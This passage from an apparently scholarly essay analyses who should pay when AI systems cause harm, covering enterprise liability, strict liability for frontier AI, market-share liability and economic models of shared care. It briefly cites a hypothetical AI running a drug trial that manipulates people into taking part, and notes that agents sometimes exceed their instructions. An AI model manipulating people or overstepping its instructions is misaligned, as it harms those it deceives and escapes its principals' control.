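*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a legal argument that would help California. A defendant usually has to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. If everyone knows that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, a company cannot defend itself by saying nobody could have predicted what a particular agent did.

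### Treating an algorithm as an employee

In these cases, a court has to examine what the company itself did. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) proposes letting courts use the rules for employees instead. It defines an *employed algorithm* as one that a company substantially controls and substantially benefits from. If such an algorithm caused harm, the company would be liable as if a human employee had done the same thing.

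The test works well for a company that builds and runs its own software. An online lender that writes its own program for approving loans clearly controls it and profits from it. The test is harder to apply to the hiring example.

| | Control over the ranking | Benefit from the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains and updates the model, and can cut off access | Fees from the vendor |
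| Vendor | Writes the scoring instruction and chooses the model | Fees from employers |
| Employer | Switches the software on and sets the cut-off | Recruiters read far fewer applications |

The developer, the vendor and the company using the software all benefit, so whether each counts as the algorithm's employer depends on control. If partial control is substantial, all three count. If a company needs enough control to decide how the software ranks people, there may be no employer, because the developer does not write the scoring instruction, the vendor cannot change the model, and the company using the software can do neither.

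Who counts as the algorithm's employer also depends on what counts as the algorithm. If it is the model alone, the obvious employer is the developer. If it is the model combined with its instruction, the obvious employer is the vendor. If it includes the cut-off that determines whose file the recruiter opens, the hiring company has a large share of the control.

The law on borrowed workers offers a way forward. When an agency lends a worker to another company and the worker injures someone, a court can ask who had the right to control the particular task. For the career-gap penalty, this test points to the vendor, which could have removed most of the problem by rewriting one instruction. If the penalty had appeared after an update to the model, the test would point to the developer. This approach is sensible, but the accountant would have to prove which part of the system caused her rejection,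 even though the proposal was supposed to make her case simpler.

Companies could also arrange their contracts so that none of them appears to have much control, as some already do by calling their workers contractors. A court could respond by looking at what each company was able to change in practice.

Petrin also notes that even if the law treated software as an agent, someone would have to show that it had committed a wrong. This is manageable for disparate impact claims, which concern results. For negligence, a court would need a standard of reasonable care for software, and it is not obvious whether to compare the ranking software with a careful recruiter or with the best rival product.

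### Whether gaps are rare

The law seldom needs such a device if harm from AI usually results from some company's failure, as *Corporate Accountability for AI* (Petrin, 2026) argues. Petrin observes that courts have so far resisted the idea that AI leaves nobody accountable, and have focused on what companies did, such as how they designed a system or whether they warned people about it. He would build on this by giving companies duties of their own, so that a court could find a company careless without first finding a careless employee.

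The hiring example supports him. The vendor never tested its score on career gaps, and the employer gave the recruiter more applications than she could read. Those failures are easy to see because the example describes what happened inside each company, but the accountant knows only that several hundred employers rejected her.

In 2015 a robot at a car-parts factory in Michigan entered an area it should not have and killed Wanda Holbrook, who worked there. Her husband sued five robotics companies. Robots do not normally do this, so it seems likely that at least one company had made a mistake. But he had to identify the mistake and the company that made it, and in 2019 one of the five persuaded the court to dismiss the claim against it. When Diamantis wrote about the case in 2021, none of the companies had settled.

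Suppose the accountant lost $100,000 and knows that exactly one of the developer, the vendor and the employer was at fault, but has no idea which. Proving a case against one company costs her $60,000 in lawyers and experts, and she won't know whether it was at fault until she has spent the money. If she knew which company to sue, she would gain $40,000. If she sues one at random, she spends $60,000 to recover an average of $33,333. If she sues them one after another until she wins, she spends an average of $120,000 to recover $100,000. It is therefore not worth suing anyone, even though there is no gap in the law and one of the companies was certainly at fault.

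US discrimination statutes reduce this problem because they generally let a court order a losing defendant to pay the winner's legal fees. In the example, she would recover $60,000 when she finally won, which would make the lawsuits worth bringing. But she would first have to come up with as much as $180,000. Ordinary negligence claims in the United States usually have no such rule.

Petrin argues that some company is usually at fault, which is probably true. But he acknowledges that claimants face considerable obstacles in proving their cases and that long supply chains make this worse. The injured person may therefore recover nothing, and the company at fault may not expect to pay. A vendor deciding whether to test its software considers how likely it is to lose a lawsuit, and it won't have to pay damages for a failure that nobody can afford to prove.

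Suing as a group does more than any theory of agency to make a claim affordable. If 1,000 applicants share the $180,000 cost of investigating all three companies, each pays $180. Even if their case costs ten times as much, each pays $1,800 to pursue a claim worth $100,000. The hearing in March 2027 may therefore decide whether most of the people scored by Workday's software have a practical way to sue.

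## Enterprise liability

The accountant cannot afford to find out which company failed her. Under *enterprise liability* she would not have to, because an enterprise would pay for the injuries that arise from its activity even if no one had been careless. Keating (2001), in *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability*, reduces the idea to two propositions: an activity should bear the cost of its characteristic accidents, and the people who profit from the activity should share that cost instead of leaving it with whoever got hurt.

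The original example is workers' compensation, which England and many American states introduced around the beginning of the twentieth century. A worker who breaks a leg in a factory receives benefits without having to show that the employer did anything wrong.

### Deterrence, spreading and fairness

Guido Calabresi, one of the founders of the economic analysis of law, argued in 1961 that a product is too cheap if its price leaves out the cost of the injuries it causes, so people buy too much of it. A company that pays for those injuries has a reason to look for precautions that no court yet requires. If it finds none, it has to raise its price, and people use the product less. Richard Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, credits Calabresi with the influential simplification of placing legal responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent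 the harm at the lowest cost. For the career-gap penalty, the vendor is the cheapest cost avoider.

Another argument for enterprise liability is that it spreads the losses that nobody prevents. In 1923 the law professor Young B. Smith argued that an injured worker cannot pass on the cost of a broken leg, while an employer can insure against such injuries and add the premium to the price of the goods, so that thousands of customers each pay a little.

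Keating's argument is about fairness. Some accidents happen even when everyone is careful, and the only way to prevent them is to give up the activity. Under a negligence rule, the people who happen to get hurt bear the losses from these accidents, while the owners and customers keep the benefits of the activity.

These arguments do not always support making the same party pay. Fleming James, an early advocate of spreading losses, proposed tax-funded social insurance, which would spread the cost more widely than any company could but give companies no new reason to prevent harm. The fairness argument applies to everyone who profits, including companies that could not have prevented the harm.

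### How American law adopted the idea and drew back

The legal historian George Priest traced the theory's influence in two articles from the 1980s. *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* (Pushaw, 2025) recounts that before 1960, an American injured by a product usually had to prove that the maker was careless. Generally, only people who had bought directly from a company could sue it under a contract, and the company could disclaim its promises. James wanted to move losses to companies that could spread them. Friedrich Kessler argued that large companies were dictating contract terms that customers had to accept. William Prosser combined their ideas into a rule that courts could apply.

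In 1964 Prosser persuaded the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law many judges follow, to adopt section 402A. The section makes commercial sellers strictly liable for injuries from products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user. Prosser cited forty cases to show that courts were already moving this way. Two decades later, Priest checked those cases and found that only three clearly supported strict liability and another five possibly did. His finding came too late to have much effect, because fourteen states had adopted the rule within three years and about forty had within roughly a decade.

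Section 402A was narrower than the theory behind it because it required a defect. Priest thought its drafters mainly had manufacturing defects in mind, such as a contaminated can of food, but from the late 1960s courts applied it to designs and warnings too. Priest also argued that the theory logically leads to absolute liability, under which a maker pays for every injury its product causes, though courts never went that far. Keating disputes the logic, and his first proposition does limit liability to accidents characteristic of the activity.

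The Institute's later summary of product liability, published in 1998, moved design cases most of the way back to negligence. Under it, the injured person in almost all design cases must prove that a feasible alternative design would have been better, judged by what the maker could have foreseen. Some courts refused to follow it, but enterprise liability for AI would still revive an approach that American product law came close to adopting and then largely abandoned.

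### One injury under five rules

Suppose a hospital uses software that recommends drug doses. The software recommends too large a dose for a patient with a rare combination of illnesses, a doctor employed by the hospital prescribes it, and the patient's kidneys fail. Her losses are $300,000. The table shows who would pay in three versions of this case, assuming the court treats the software as a product.

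| Rule | Everyone took reasonable care | The doctor ignored an obvious error | The vendor overlooked a safer design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Nobody | The doctor | The vendor, if it should have known better |
| Vicarious liability | Nobody | The hospital | The vendor, if one of its employees was careless |
| Product liability for a defective design | Nobody | Nobody, if the design was sound | The vendor |
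| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Probably nobody | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |
| Enterprise liability | The enterprise | The enterprise | The enterprise |

The rules differ most when everyone took care. The patient then bears the whole $300,000 under every rule except enterprise liability, because even vicarious liability requires that somebody was careless. Keating wrote in *Products Liability as Enterprise Liability* that enterprise liability is about activities rather than actions.

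The table does not specify which companies make up "the enterprise", and this is the hardest question in applying enterprise liability to AI.

### Weil's proposal for frontier AI

People who blast rock with dynamite or keep tigers pay for the resulting injuries even if they were careful. Courts reserve this rule for uncommon activities that remain very risky despite reasonable care, so software for drug doses would probably not qualify. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that training and releasing the most advanced AI systems should qualify.

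Weil's reason is that courts in negligence cases examine too little of the defendant's conduct. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court might ask whether an AI developer ran the usual safety tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. Weil thinks the decision to release matters more, because nobody knows how to make such systems reliably safe and the usual tests may not be enough.

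Judges disagree about what the dynamite rule is for. Keating contrasts two cases about dangerous cargo. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), the Washington Supreme Court imposed strict liability for transporting gasoline by truck, although the carrier had no practical way to avoid the highways. One judge added that the carrier could spread the loss among its customers. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Posner refused to impose strict liability for shipping a toxic chemical through Chicago by rail. He thought that careful maintenance made a leak very unlikely and that rerouting would cost too much. For Posner, strict liability is useful when care is not enough but a company could prevent accidents by reducing or relocating the activity.

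Even on Posner's narrower view, Weil's argument is good if delaying a release is the only precaution that works. It is weaker for a risk that ordinary testing would catch, like the career-gap penalty.

A catastrophe could also leave any developer unable to pay the damages it owes, even with insurance. Weil therefore proposes *punitive damages* (damages beyond the victim's loss) for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The developer would pay for those injuries and for the risk that a system that manipulates people could have done something much worse.

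Courts can charge a developer for a possible catastrophe through near-miss cases only if near misses are common. Suppose a developer and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion per incident. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could spread the charge for a $10 trillion catastrophe across them. With ten near misses, the limit would be $100 billion. Nobody knows the ratio, and courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that did not happen.

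Weil accepts that liability does little about harms with long chains of causes, and that governments may have to approve systems in advance if near misses prove rare. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) goes further, calling tort liability inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects perverse. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate and reduce risks before anyone gets hurt.

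Weil's proposal is narrower than enterprise liability because it covers only exceptionally dangerous systems, but it is also broader because punitive damages could make a developer pay far more than the injuries cost.

### Two cases where nobody could identify the maker

American courts have also used the phrase "enterprise liability" for a different problem, in which one of several companies caused an injury but nobody can tell which.

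*Hall v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours* (1972) concerned blasting caps, small devices that set off explosives. Thirteen children were hurt in separate accidents, and the explosions often destroyed any sign of who made the cap. The children's lawyers sued six manufacturers, which made up nearly the whole American industry, and their trade association, arguing that the caps should have carried warnings.

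Judge Jack Weinstein refused to dismiss the case. If the children could show that one of the six manufacturers had probably made the cap, each manufacturer would have to prove that it had not. Weinstein reasoned that the manufacturers could be said to control the risk jointly because they followed common safety practices and had handed some safety work to their association. He warned that this approach might be fair for an industry of five or ten producers but unreasonable for one with countless small producers.

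The California Supreme Court considered such an industry in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and after so many years she could not identify which one had made the drug her mother took. The court thought 200 companies were too many for the approach in *Hall*, and noted that the government had a large part in setting the industry's standards.

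Instead, the court allowed her to sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each would owe a part of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took. Over many such cases, each company should pay for roughly the harm its own pills caused.

An AI supply chain can produce the same difficulty. Suppose the employer used three vendors' ranking software and kept no record of which one scored the accountant. She would be in much the same position as Sindell, and a court could make a vendor with 40% of the market pay $40,000 of her $100,000 loss.

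Market-share liability works only if the products are equally dangerous, as DES pills were. If one vendor had tested how its software treated career gaps and the others had not, the careful vendor would still pay damages in full proportion to its market share. Software also leaves records, so a court can often identify the product involved by ordering someone to hand over the records. The Workday rulings show how hard it can be to get such an order, but the information still exists, unlike the decades-old pharmacy records in the DES cases.

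The more important difference is that the developer, the vendor and the employer each contributed to the rejection by doing something different to the same job application, rather than by making rival versions of the same product. Market share is not a basis for dividing responsibility among them, because the developer's share of the model market is unrelated to how much its model contributed to the rejection compared with the employer's cut-off.

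*Hall* is closer in one respect, since it rested on joint control. Vendors that wrote a testing standard together through a trade association might resemble the makers of blasting caps in that case. That could discourage vendors from writing a standard, which would be unfortunate.

### Treating separate companies as one enterprise

Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, proposes joint liability for the companies that make a self-driving car, but only for accidents that nobody can explain. If many cars of one model speed up by themselves, a court can infer a defect even if engineers never find it. An Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for sudden acceleration even though the victims had not isolated the cause. Vladeck is concerned with unexplained accidents that show no such pattern.

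In his example, a woman darts in front of a car programmed to avoid hitting people above all else. The car could swerve into a wall, which its passengers would probably survive, or brake hard. Instead, it brakes gently and hits her. Nothing mechanical has failed, and a jury might even find the car's response reasonable, since it protected the passengers. To win a product liability case, she would probably have to prove that a better design existed, and both sides would hire expensive experts.

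Vladeck would compensate her without proof of fault. He argues that she should not bear a loss she did not cause, that the companies can absorb it or spread it through the price, that everyone saves the cost of an inconclusive lawsuit, and that predictable liability is better for innovation than uncertain liability. (Since she ran into the road, her own innocence is less obvious than he makes it sound.)

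The remaining question is who pays. The car's manufacturer is the usual defendant, but another company may have supplied the sensors or the driving software. If the manufacturer alone pays, that supplier has less reason to improve its part. The manufacturer would need evidence of a defect to recover the money from the supplier, and nobody has that evidence.

Vladeck adapts the doctrine of *common enterprise*, which US courts use against groups of related companies, often in fraud cases. If judges find signs such as shared control, shared offices and mixed funds, they hold each company liable for what the others did. Vladeck would not require those signs, only that the companies work towards a common end, such as building a driverless car.

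*Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (Chan, 2022) extends enterprise liability to physicians, hospitals and the manufacturers of medical AI. Existing law gives each of them separate duties, so an injured patient may be unable to sue any of them successfully. A doctor who followed normal practice may not be liable. A manufacturer can often satisfy its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient, even though the doctor may not understand how the system works. Proving a defect is also difficult. Chan cites a patient who sued the maker of a surgical robot and lost. The trial court had not let a physician experienced in robotic surgery testify for him, because the physician did not know enough about the robot's technology.

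If the patient with kidney failure could treat the doctor, the hospital and the vendor as one enterprise, she would not need to prove which of them was at fault. Chan argues that this would make compensation easier and give all of them strong incentives to be careful. But each one's incentive depends on how they divide the compensation. A doctor who had to pay a third of every loss might check each dose more carefully, or might stop using software that is more accurate than doctors.

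Neither proposal fits the accountant's case well. Vladeck's covers only inexplicable accidents, and a test on matched applications would explain her rejections. The vendor and the employer share the aim of ranking applicants, but the developer aims to sell a general-purpose model, so it is part of their enterprise only if "common end" means something as loose as making money from AI.

### Logue's three conditions

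Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, asks when enterprise liability is justified and answers with three conditions.

- The AI enterprise must be the cheapest avoider of the harm among those that liability could deter.
- Consumers must be "systematically undeterrable". People misjudge risks, and their health and disability insurers do not charge them more for using a dangerous AI product, so they have little financial reason to choose a safer one.
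- The risk that remains must be idiosyncratic and insurable. This means that it strikes people separately, as car crashes usually do, so that an insurer can predict the total and the enterprise can include it in the price.

Logue concludes that injuries from self-driving cars, medical AI and robots meet all three. He outlines a federal law modelled on workers' compensation, under which manufacturers and deployers would pay for every physical injury arising from the use of their AI systems. An agency would decide claims and award benefits from a fixed schedule, including some for pain and suffering, and victims could no longer bring ordinary state-law claims for those injuries. Congress created a comparable scheme for childhood vaccines in 1986. As Vladeck explains, a tax on vaccines pays for a fund that compensates injured children, though they can still sue if they find the offer inadequate.

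The conditions for enterprise liability do not depend on AI. A 2019 article from the Cato Institute proposed making automakers pay for accidents in all cars on public roads, self-driving or not.

Financial advice fails the third condition. If an AI adviser has a million clients and the stock market falls by 30%, nearly all of them lose money in the same week. No insurer could cover those losses, and the adviser could not have prevented them. Logue would therefore hold AI advisers to strict duties of care and loyalty and make them pay for failing to execute a client's instructions, but not for bad luck in the market.

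Physical injuries are not always separate events either. If one update made dosing software recommend excessive doses at 2,000 hospitals overnight, the resulting injuries would all have the same cause. Because a few developers supply many vendors, such shared failures could be a bigger problem for AI than for factories.

The accountant would get nothing from Logue's statute, because she suffered no physical injury. It is less clear whether his conditions exclude people like her.

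She meets the first one easily, because the vendor could have found the penalty with a cheap test.

The second condition was written with consumers in mind, and the accountant is not a consumer of the product. The customer is the employer, which can choose other software and may well do so if it has to share the cost. Health insurance is irrelevant to the accountant's loss, but she has even less power to avoid the software than a consumer would, since she can't tell which employers use it. Her case for protection is therefore at least as strong as a consumer's, though for a different reason.

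The third condition causes trouble. The penalty affected every applicant with a career gap at every employer that used the software, so the losses came together. But the vendor caused these losses and could have stopped them, whereas the financial adviser could not control the market. An insurer might cover the risk if vendors tested their scores, but insurers have been moving toward excluding such claims.

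Rejection also differs from kidney failure because it is a normal result of hiring. If 400 people apply for one job, 399 will not get it, and a scheme that paid for every rejection "arising from" AI would pay nearly all 399. To limit payment to wrongful rejections, someone would have to decide how a good ranking system should have scored each applicant, which brings back much of the dispute over defects that enterprise liability was supposed to avoid.

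Finally, part of the accountant's loss is another applicant's gain, because someone else got the job she would have had. The loss to society is closer to the difference in value to the employer between her and the weaker candidate it hired, plus any harm from shutting carers out of work. A vendor that paid all her lost earnings could therefore be paying for more harm than its mistake caused, which is a problem for the deterrence argument but not for the fairness argument.

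All this supports the view in *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) that different uses of AI and different harms need different rules. The patient with kidney failure is a good candidate for a no-fault scheme. The accountant probably needs a rule that requires some proof that the ranking was wrong or discriminatory, but doesn't require her to find out who made it so.

### Charging companies that did nothing wrong

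Under enterprise liability, even a vendor that tested its dosing software as well as possible would pay $300,000 for the damage to the patient's kidneys. Keating would say this is not unfair, because liability is not a form of blame and the patient did nothing wrong either. One innocent party has to bear the loss, and only the vendor profited from the risk. A careful vendor should also have fewer injuries to pay for than a careless one.

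Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that supporters of strict enterprise liability usually ignore the cost of insurance. An injured patient probably has health insurance already, so a liability policy that covers the same hospital bills duplicates it, and patients, whom the rule is meant to protect, end up paying for both. Suppose each patient faces expected injury costs of $100 a year. If strict liability reduced that to $90 but added $25 per patient to the cost of insurance, each patient would be $15 worse off.

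A statute could avoid the duplication by covering only what health insurance does not. But then health insurers would bear much of the cost of unsafe software, and the vendor would have less reason to improve it. Letting health insurers claim the money back from the vendor would restore the incentive but add paperwork. Nobody can work out from theory alone whether a no-fault scheme saves enough in legal fees to be worthwhile.

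### Where the enterprise ends

Many companies contribute to a single dose recommendation, including the firm that rents out the servers. Calabresi recognized that it is also a mistake to charge an activity with costs that do not belong to it, because the product becomes too expensive and people use too little of it.

Young B. Smith suggested a test for employer liability that could also apply here, which is whether the business exposed outsiders to the kind of risk that led to the injury. Drivers on errands for an employer sometimes make detours for private reasons, so accidents on those detours are a characteristic risk of employing drivers. By the same reasoning, wrong doses are a characteristic risk for companies that sell dosing software and hospitals that rely on it, but not for companies that rent out servers. The model's developer is harder to classify, because wrong doses are a characteristic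 risk of its business if it markets the model to medical companies, but arguably not if its terms forbid medical use and it enforces them.

Even a no-fault scheme that specifies which companies it covers would need a way to determine which injuries qualify. Some patients' kidneys fail at the correct dose, or without any drug, so an agency would have to decide whether the software caused the failure. Some patients would therefore still have to argue about causes.

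### Small firms and open models

A large vendor can spread its losses over thousands of hospitals, but a new company with three customers cannot. The new company may have to buy insurance from an insurer that does not know how safe the product is. If it goes without insurance, it may have no money to compensate victims. Requiring insurance would protect victims, but it would also favour established companies.

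Weil's general reply to worries about innovation is that if a system does more good than harm, its customers should be willing to pay a price that covers the harm. This is reasonable for a company that sells access to its model, but it works less well for a developer that publishes its model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download. Many people benefit from such a model without paying the developer, so the developer has no price it can raise to cover the harm. It also can't withdraw the model once people have copies.

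Liability could fall on the companies that build products on open models, since they have customers and can test the finished product. But if only they were liable, the developer would have no financial reason to withhold a model that was too dangerous to release. The developer loses control of the model at release, so there is a case for holding it liable for dangers it could have found by then and holding the downstream companies liable for the rest. This would be close to a negligence rule, which Ramakrishnan has defended, with qualifications, for developers of general-purpose models.

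### Whether victims would take less care

People might be less careful if compensation is automatic. A patient might not bother to list the other drugs she takes, or a pedestrian might rely on self-driving cars to stop. Calabresi claimed that workers' compensation had an enormous effect on the number of workplace accidents. Posner points out that he cited no data, and that later research left it unclear whether workers' compensation had any systematic effect. Some of that research suggests that injuries may have increased because workers became less careful.

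Most people have strong reasons to avoid kidney failure even if they would be compensated, and a fixed schedule of benefits rarely makes up for it. A scheme could also pay less to people who knowingly took an unreasonable risk. Section 402A originally allowed a similar defence, though many courts later rejected it. The concern that compensation makes victims less careful is most serious where they control much of the danger, as pedestrians do. It hardly applies to the accountant, who could have avoided the penalty only by hiding the three years she spent caring for her father.

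## Which allocation rules give each party a reason to take care

A rule can guarantee that victims are compensated without giving any company a reason to take care. A victim mainly needs somebody to pay, but preventing the harm is harder because every company whose precautions matter needs its own reason to take them.

Suppose the ranking software has a 10% chance of doing $1,000,000 of harm to job applicants. The vendor can lower that chance by four percentage points by spending $25,000 on testing its scores. The employer can lower it by another four points, whatever the vendor does, by spending $25,000 on having someone read a sample of the low-ranked files.

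| Who takes care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Spending on care | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| One company | 6% | $60,000 | $25,000 | $85,000 |
| Both companies | 2% | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |

Each precaution costs $25,000 and prevents $40,000 of expected harm, so both are worth taking. But a company compares the $25,000 with what it saves for itself. If it pays damages whenever harm occurs, whether or not it was careful, the precaution saves it 4% of what it would have to pay. It takes care only if it stands to lose more than $625,000 of its own money ($25,000 divided by 4%).

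### Shavell's model of a single injurer

The standard economic model starts with one injurer. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) supposes that the injurer spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident is *p*(*x*), and an accident does harm *h*. The total expected cost is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, and the best level of care, *x*\*, minimizes this total.

Under strict liability, the injurer pays *h* after every accident. Its expected cost is therefore the same total, and it chooses *x*\*. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it spent less than the court requires. If the court requires *x*\*, the injurer again chooses *x*\*, because spending less would make it liable for damages and spending more would gain it nothing.

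Under strict liability, a court needs to know only how much harm occurred, while under negligence it must also work out how much care was worthwhile and how much the injurer took. Unless injurers are strictly liable, they have no reason to take precautions that courts cannot observe, such as having an engineer read test results patiently.

The rules also affect how much of a risky activity takes place, as Shavell argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose the software is worth $60,000 to the vendor and the employer together. Under negligence, they spend $50,000 on care, owe nothing more and go ahead, although applicants bear another $20,000 in costs, which brings the total to $70,000. Under strict liability, a single company that made both the vendor's and the employer's decisions would give up the software because it would have to pay the full $70,000.

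Liability matters less if the people at risk are customers who can see how dangerous each product is. They pay less for a dangerous product, so its maker has a reason to make it safer even if nobody can sue. The rejected accountant buys nothing from the vendor, so her preferences do not affect the product's price.

### Why splitting the bill fails

If the vendor and the employer each pay half of any harm, whether or not they took care, neither has a financial reason to take precautions. Each stands to lose $500,000, and a $25,000 precaution reduces its expected damages by only $20,000. Without precautions, each expects to pay $50,000. If both took precautions, each would spend $25,000 on them and expect to pay $10,000 in damages, a total of $35,000. Both would be better off, but each would still save $5,000 by skipping its own precaution.

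No split gives both companies a reason to act, because each needs a share of at least 62.5%, and two such shares add up to 125%. Adding companies makes the problem worse, because three that share equally save only about $13,300 each.

The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). He showed that when nobody can observe how hard each member of a team works, and the members divide everything they produce among themselves, no way of dividing it leads every member to put in the best level of effort.

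*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives the proof. At the best level of effort, one more dollar's worth of work by any member produces exactly one more dollar for the team. A member will do that last bit of work only if her pay rises by the full dollar. With *n* members, total pay would have to rise by *n* dollars, but the team has only one extra dollar to divide.

That argument covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly. For other rules, suppose one member slacks off slightly. Nobody can tell who did it, so a rule that deters everyone must cut each member's pay by at least what that member would gain from slacking, which is about the value of the lost output. In a team of *n* members, the cuts add up to at least about *n* times the lost output, but a team that shares out everything it produces cannot cut total pay by more than the output it lost.

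The same reasoning applies to companies that share a loss, but Holmström's members can adjust their effort by tiny amounts, while many precautions can only be taken in large steps. If each precaution in the example cost $15,000, an equal split would be enough, because each company would still save $20,000. Under an equal split, the vendor would also still have reason to run the $10,000 test in the discussion of willful blindness. Sharing the loss mostly discourages precautions whose benefits are only moderately larger than their costs.

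### Putting the whole bill on one company

If the law makes the employer pay for everything, the employer takes care because doing so saves it $40,000, but the vendor doesn't because it would save nothing. The total cost is $85,000, which is less than under equal shares but $15,000 more than necessary.

The employer could close the gap by paying the vendor to run its test. The test is worth $40,000 to the employer and costs the vendor $25,000, so a price of $30,000 would benefit both. But the employer must be able to check that the vendor ran a proper test. Otherwise the vendor can take the money and send a reassuring report. If checking costs more than $15,000, the deal is not worth making. Asking the vendor to share the damages instead would bring back the problem of the split.

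Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that verification will become the scarce resource. In their model, the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling, but verifying the result still takes human time and expertise, so companies find it profitable to use systems that nobody has properly verified. If that is right, an employer will often be unable to confirm that its vendor took the care it paid for, and it will matter more which company the law holds liable.

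### Joint and several liability

Joint and several liability makes it easier for the applicants to collect, but it may not change what each company finally pays. If the company that pays the applicants can recover half from the other, and both have enough money, each ends up paying $500,000, as under equal shares, so again neither takes care.

The companies may also need a second lawsuit to decide how much each of them owes. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time cost a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive through the liability system.

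### Negligence, and who has to prove it

A negligence rule can make both companies careful. Suppose the employer is careful and the vendor is deciding whether to test. If the vendor tests, it spends $25,000 and owes nothing. If it doesn't, there is a 6% chance of harm, and as the only careless company it would owe the full $1,000,000. Its expected bill is $60,000 if the applicants can always prove its carelessness, and $60,000 × *q* if they can prove it only a fraction *q* of the time. The vendor therefore tests if *q* is above 5/12, or about 42%. The employer faces the same choice.

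This is consistent with Holmström, because the court looks at what each company did, while the members of a team in his model see only the joint result. Also, when both companies are careful, the applicants bear the loss, so the companies don't divide it.

A negligence rule depends heavily on evidence. Shavell (2018) gives the example of drivers who text at the wheel because they expect that nobody could prove it. Applicants would similarly have trouble proving carelessness if the vendor kept its test results confidential. If they could prove it only 30% of the time, a careless vendor would expect to pay $18,000, and skipping the test would be cheaper.

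A court could shift the burden of proof by presuming that a company was careless unless it shows otherwise. Suppose careful companies can always show it, and careless ones fool the court one time in five. The careless vendor's expected bill is then 80% of $60,000, or $48,000, so it tests. The presumption works only if care leaves evidence that carelessness does not. If neither company could ever prove that it had been careful, both would always be liable and would again split the bill. Shavell shows that if the evidence is merely unreliable, companies may take too much care, since extra precautions are a cheap way to avoid being mistaken for careless.

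Causation creates another difficulty when both companies are careless. The usual rule makes a company liable only if its carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. With two careless companies, the chance of harm is 10%, and each company's carelessness accounts for four of the ten points. Each can truthfully say there is a 60% chance the harm would have happened even if it had been careful. A court that considers them one at a time therefore finds neither liable, so neither has a reason to change. If only one company were careless, it would be liable, because the chance of harm would be 6% and its carelessness would account for four of the six points.

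The court could solve this problem by considering the companies' carelessness together, since it accounts for eight of the ten points. It could also make each careless company prove that it did not cause the harm. Or it could use *proportional liability*, under which each company pays in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. In the example, a careless company would pay 40% of the harm if the other was also careless, and two-thirds if the other was careful. Either way, its expected bill is $40,000, which equals the expected harm its carelessness adds, so both companies take care. But the court must be able to estimate those probabilities, and the applicants recover only part of their loss.

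### Charging each company for the full harm

Charging each company $1,000,000 if the harm occurs also gives both a reason to be careful, because each then saves $40,000 by spending $25,000. The applicants receive $1,000,000, and the government receives the other $1,000,000.

This is the liability version of a solution to Holmström's problem. Border shows that a team can reach the best level of effort if it is willing to forfeit money. Each member gets a fixed bonus if the team produces the best possible result and nothing if the result is even slightly worse. Nobody wants to be the one who costs everyone the bonus, and the members do not share the forfeited money.

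The drawback is that the companies together pay for more harm than they cause. If both are careful, each spends $25,000 on care and expects to pay $20,000 in damages. Their combined cost is $90,000, although the true cost is $70,000. If the software were worth $80,000 to them, they would give it up even though it is worth more than its true cost. The government could correct this by returning $10,000 to each company whether or not any harm occurred.

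Concealment is harder to deal with. After an accident, the companies owe $2,000,000 between them, and the applicants would receive half of that. If the companies offered the applicants $1,200,000 to settle quietly, both groups would gain and the government would get nothing.

The solution also assumes that companies care only about their average costs. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, shows that it does not generally work for people who dislike risk. A small vendor that one judgment could ruin probably dislikes risk.

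### When a company cannot pay

Suppose the vendor is judgment-proof, with only $300,000 available for damages after any spending on care. Even if it is legally liable for the full $1,000,000, a precaution saves it at most 4% of $300,000, or $12,000. The table compares the rules for a solvent vendor and for this one, leaving aside private deals.

| Rule | Both companies can pay | The vendor has only $300,000 |
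|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Nobody acts: $100,000 | Nobody acts: $100,000 |
| All liability on the employer | Employer acts: $85,000 | Employer acts: $85,000 |
| All liability on the vendor | Vendor acts: $85,000 | Nobody acts: $100,000 |
| Joint and several, with equal contribution | Nobody acts: $100,000 | Employer acts: $85,000 |
| Negligence, if every careless company is found liable | Both act: $70,000 | Employer acts: $85,000 |
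| Each company pays the full harm | Both act: $70,000 | Employer acts: $85,000 |

No rule in the table makes the poor vendor careful. The negligence rule comes closest, because taking care removes the vendor's whole liability instead of reducing it by a few points. If the employer takes care and proof is certain, a vendor would need about $417,000 before it would take care under negligence, compared with $625,000 if it had to pay for the full harm regardless of care.

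Joint and several liability gives the employer more reason to take care when the vendor is poor than when it is rich. The employer can recover only $300,000 from a poor vendor, so it stands to lose $700,000, and sampling the files saves it $28,000. The employer also has a reason to check a vendor's finances before buying. Under equal shares, it would owe $500,000 however poor the vendor was.

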